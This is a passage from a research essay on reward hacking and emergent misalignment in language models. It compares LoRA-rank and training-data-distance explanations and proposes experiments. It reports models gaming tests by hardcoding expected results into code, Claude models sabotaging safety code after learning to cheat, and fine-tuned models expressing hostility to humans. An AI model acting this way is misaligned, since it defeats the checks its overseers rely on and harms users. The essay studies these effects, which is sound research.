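TRACE depends on the exploit being quick. In *Countdown-Code*, the small model that changed the target first had to write an expression and calculate its value, so the exploit might not produce a reward much earlier than an honest solution would. Conversely, a policy that had honestly become much better at easy problems might reach the answers early and look as if it were exploiting the reward. When a 1.5-billion-weight policy learned to exploit a bug in the programming reward, it stopped writing any reasoning, so there was none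 for TRACE to cut short.

### Why narrow training spreads

Cheating learned on one task can carry over to others. Khalifa and colleagues tested their policies on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, and had a language model check solutions that passed the visible tests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share that cheated rose from 3 percent before any training to 38 percent after reinforcement learning on the arithmetic game. The policy couldn't cheat the way it had practiced, so it wrote the expected test results into its code. Khalifa and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which Claude models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety code.

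Most research on emergent misalignment uses fine-tuning on written examples rather than training with rewards. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and some then expressed hostility to humans in unrelated conversations. Simplicity may explain this. A small update may not be able to store the rule "write insecure code, but otherwise behave as before". Making the whole model more malicious might be easier if pretraining has already given it a way to represent malicious characters.

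In the FAR.AI study *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) tested this idea by varying the rank of the LoRA update. For a 5,000 × 5,000 weight matrix, a rank-2 update has 20,000 adjustable numbers, a rank-50 update has 500,000 and a rank-512 update has 5.1 million. Cundy predicted that misalignment would peak at intermediate ranks, because a very low-rank update would learn too little of anything and a very high-rank update would have room to learn insecure coding as a separate skill.

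Cundy fine-tuned a coding model with 32 billion weights at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, using three random seeds per rank. Higher ranks always fitted new examples of insecure code better. Average misalignment rose until about rank 50 and then fell, as predicted.

The evidence is weak, however, as Cundy acknowledges. Only about 2 percent of answers were misaligned, and two questions accounted for most of the effect. Misalignment was still statistically significant at high ranks, where it should disappear if the explanation is right. Better-trained models also answered more questions with code, which the evaluation tended to discard as incoherent, so some of the decline may come from the scoring. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that other work found emergent misalignment even with rank-1 updates, and it has also been found with full fine-tuning.

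A related effect peaks much more clearly at an intermediate LoRA rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love a certain animal, had it write lists of numbers, and then fine-tuned a copy of the model on those lists. The copy sometimes acquired the preference, although the lists never mentioned animals. When the animal was a wolf, the model named it in 9 percent of answers without fine-tuning. After LoRA fine-tuning, the copy named it in 1 percent at rank 2, 50 percent at rank 32 and 10 percent at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

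### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer a rival account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They think fine-tuning changes a model most on prompts that it already represents as similar to the training data. If so, one can predict before fine-tuning where misalignment will appear.

Researchers ran each original model on the fine-tuning prompts and averaged its internal activity at a middle layer. They then measured how far the model's activity on each of 822 test prompts was from this average, using one minus the cosine of the angle between the two. They fine-tuned the models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and used a language model to rate how harmful each answer was. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended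 to get more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

The figure of −0.73 overstates how well one can predict a single answer. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the layer that worked best for each model, though many other layers gave similar results. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activity on test prompts before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards.

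Changing the training data gives stronger evidence than a correlation. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content. The code versions caused less misalignment on ordinary questions, with an average difference of 52.5 percent. This fits the distance account, because a request for advice resembles an ordinary question more than a request for code does. It might also help explain why Cundy, who used insecure code, saw misalignment in only about 2 percent of answers.

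They also argue against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches on an evil character. When they instructed the original models to be evil, harm no longer declined consistently with distance from the training data. The internal changes also differed between datasets. In one model trained on bad medical advice, 4.5 percent of answers were misaligned. Removing the direction in its activity associated with this misalignment lowered the rate to 1.3 percent, but removing the corresponding direction from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 percent.

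Adding a random word fragment to a question, or rewording it, sometimes changed the harmfulness of the answers a great deal, and distance barely predicted these changes. A direction that the researchers fitted to the fine-tuned model's harm scores predicted them better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but they could fit it only after fine-tuning had made the model harmful.

### Telling the explanations apart

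Cundy's account explains why the amount of spread might depend on the size of the update, and the account from Li and colleagues explains which prompts it reaches. The experiments on animal preferences suggest that both may be right, because the effect depended on both the rank and the similarity between training and testing. At rank 32, the copy named wolves in 50 percent of answers when the test used the same system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) as the fine-tuning, but in only 13 percent when it had none.

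To separate the explanations, researchers could fine-tune one model on one dataset at many ranks, and also without LoRA, and stop all the runs at the same level of fit to the data. They could then test every version on prompts at many distances from the data. If limited capacity causes the spread, it should shrink at high ranks even on prompts fairly close to the training data. If distance is the cause, harm should fall off with distance in the same way at every rank, and rewriting the data should have a larger effect than changing the rank. The tests would need more than the handful of questions Cundy used and would have to control for surface features. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure misalignment almost immediately, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones.

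The simplicity account also predicts that a narrow solution exists but is harder for training to find. Zhang and colleagues looked for one by trying different learning rate schedules during fine-tuning. None of their runs clearly produced a model with an equally low training loss and better behavior elsewhere. Narrow solutions may be rare, or changing the learning rate may just be a poor way to find them.

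Neither explanation has been tested on policies trained with rewards. Li and colleagues used only fine-tuning on written examples, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning trains on text it generates, which changes as it learns, so its distance from the training data changes too. *Countdown-Code* would be a good place to start, because its exploit is easy to count and already spreads to ordinary programming. Researchers could measure how far each HumanEval problem is from the arithmetic game in the starting model's activity, train policies with updates of different ranks, and see whether distance or rank better predicts where the policies cheat.
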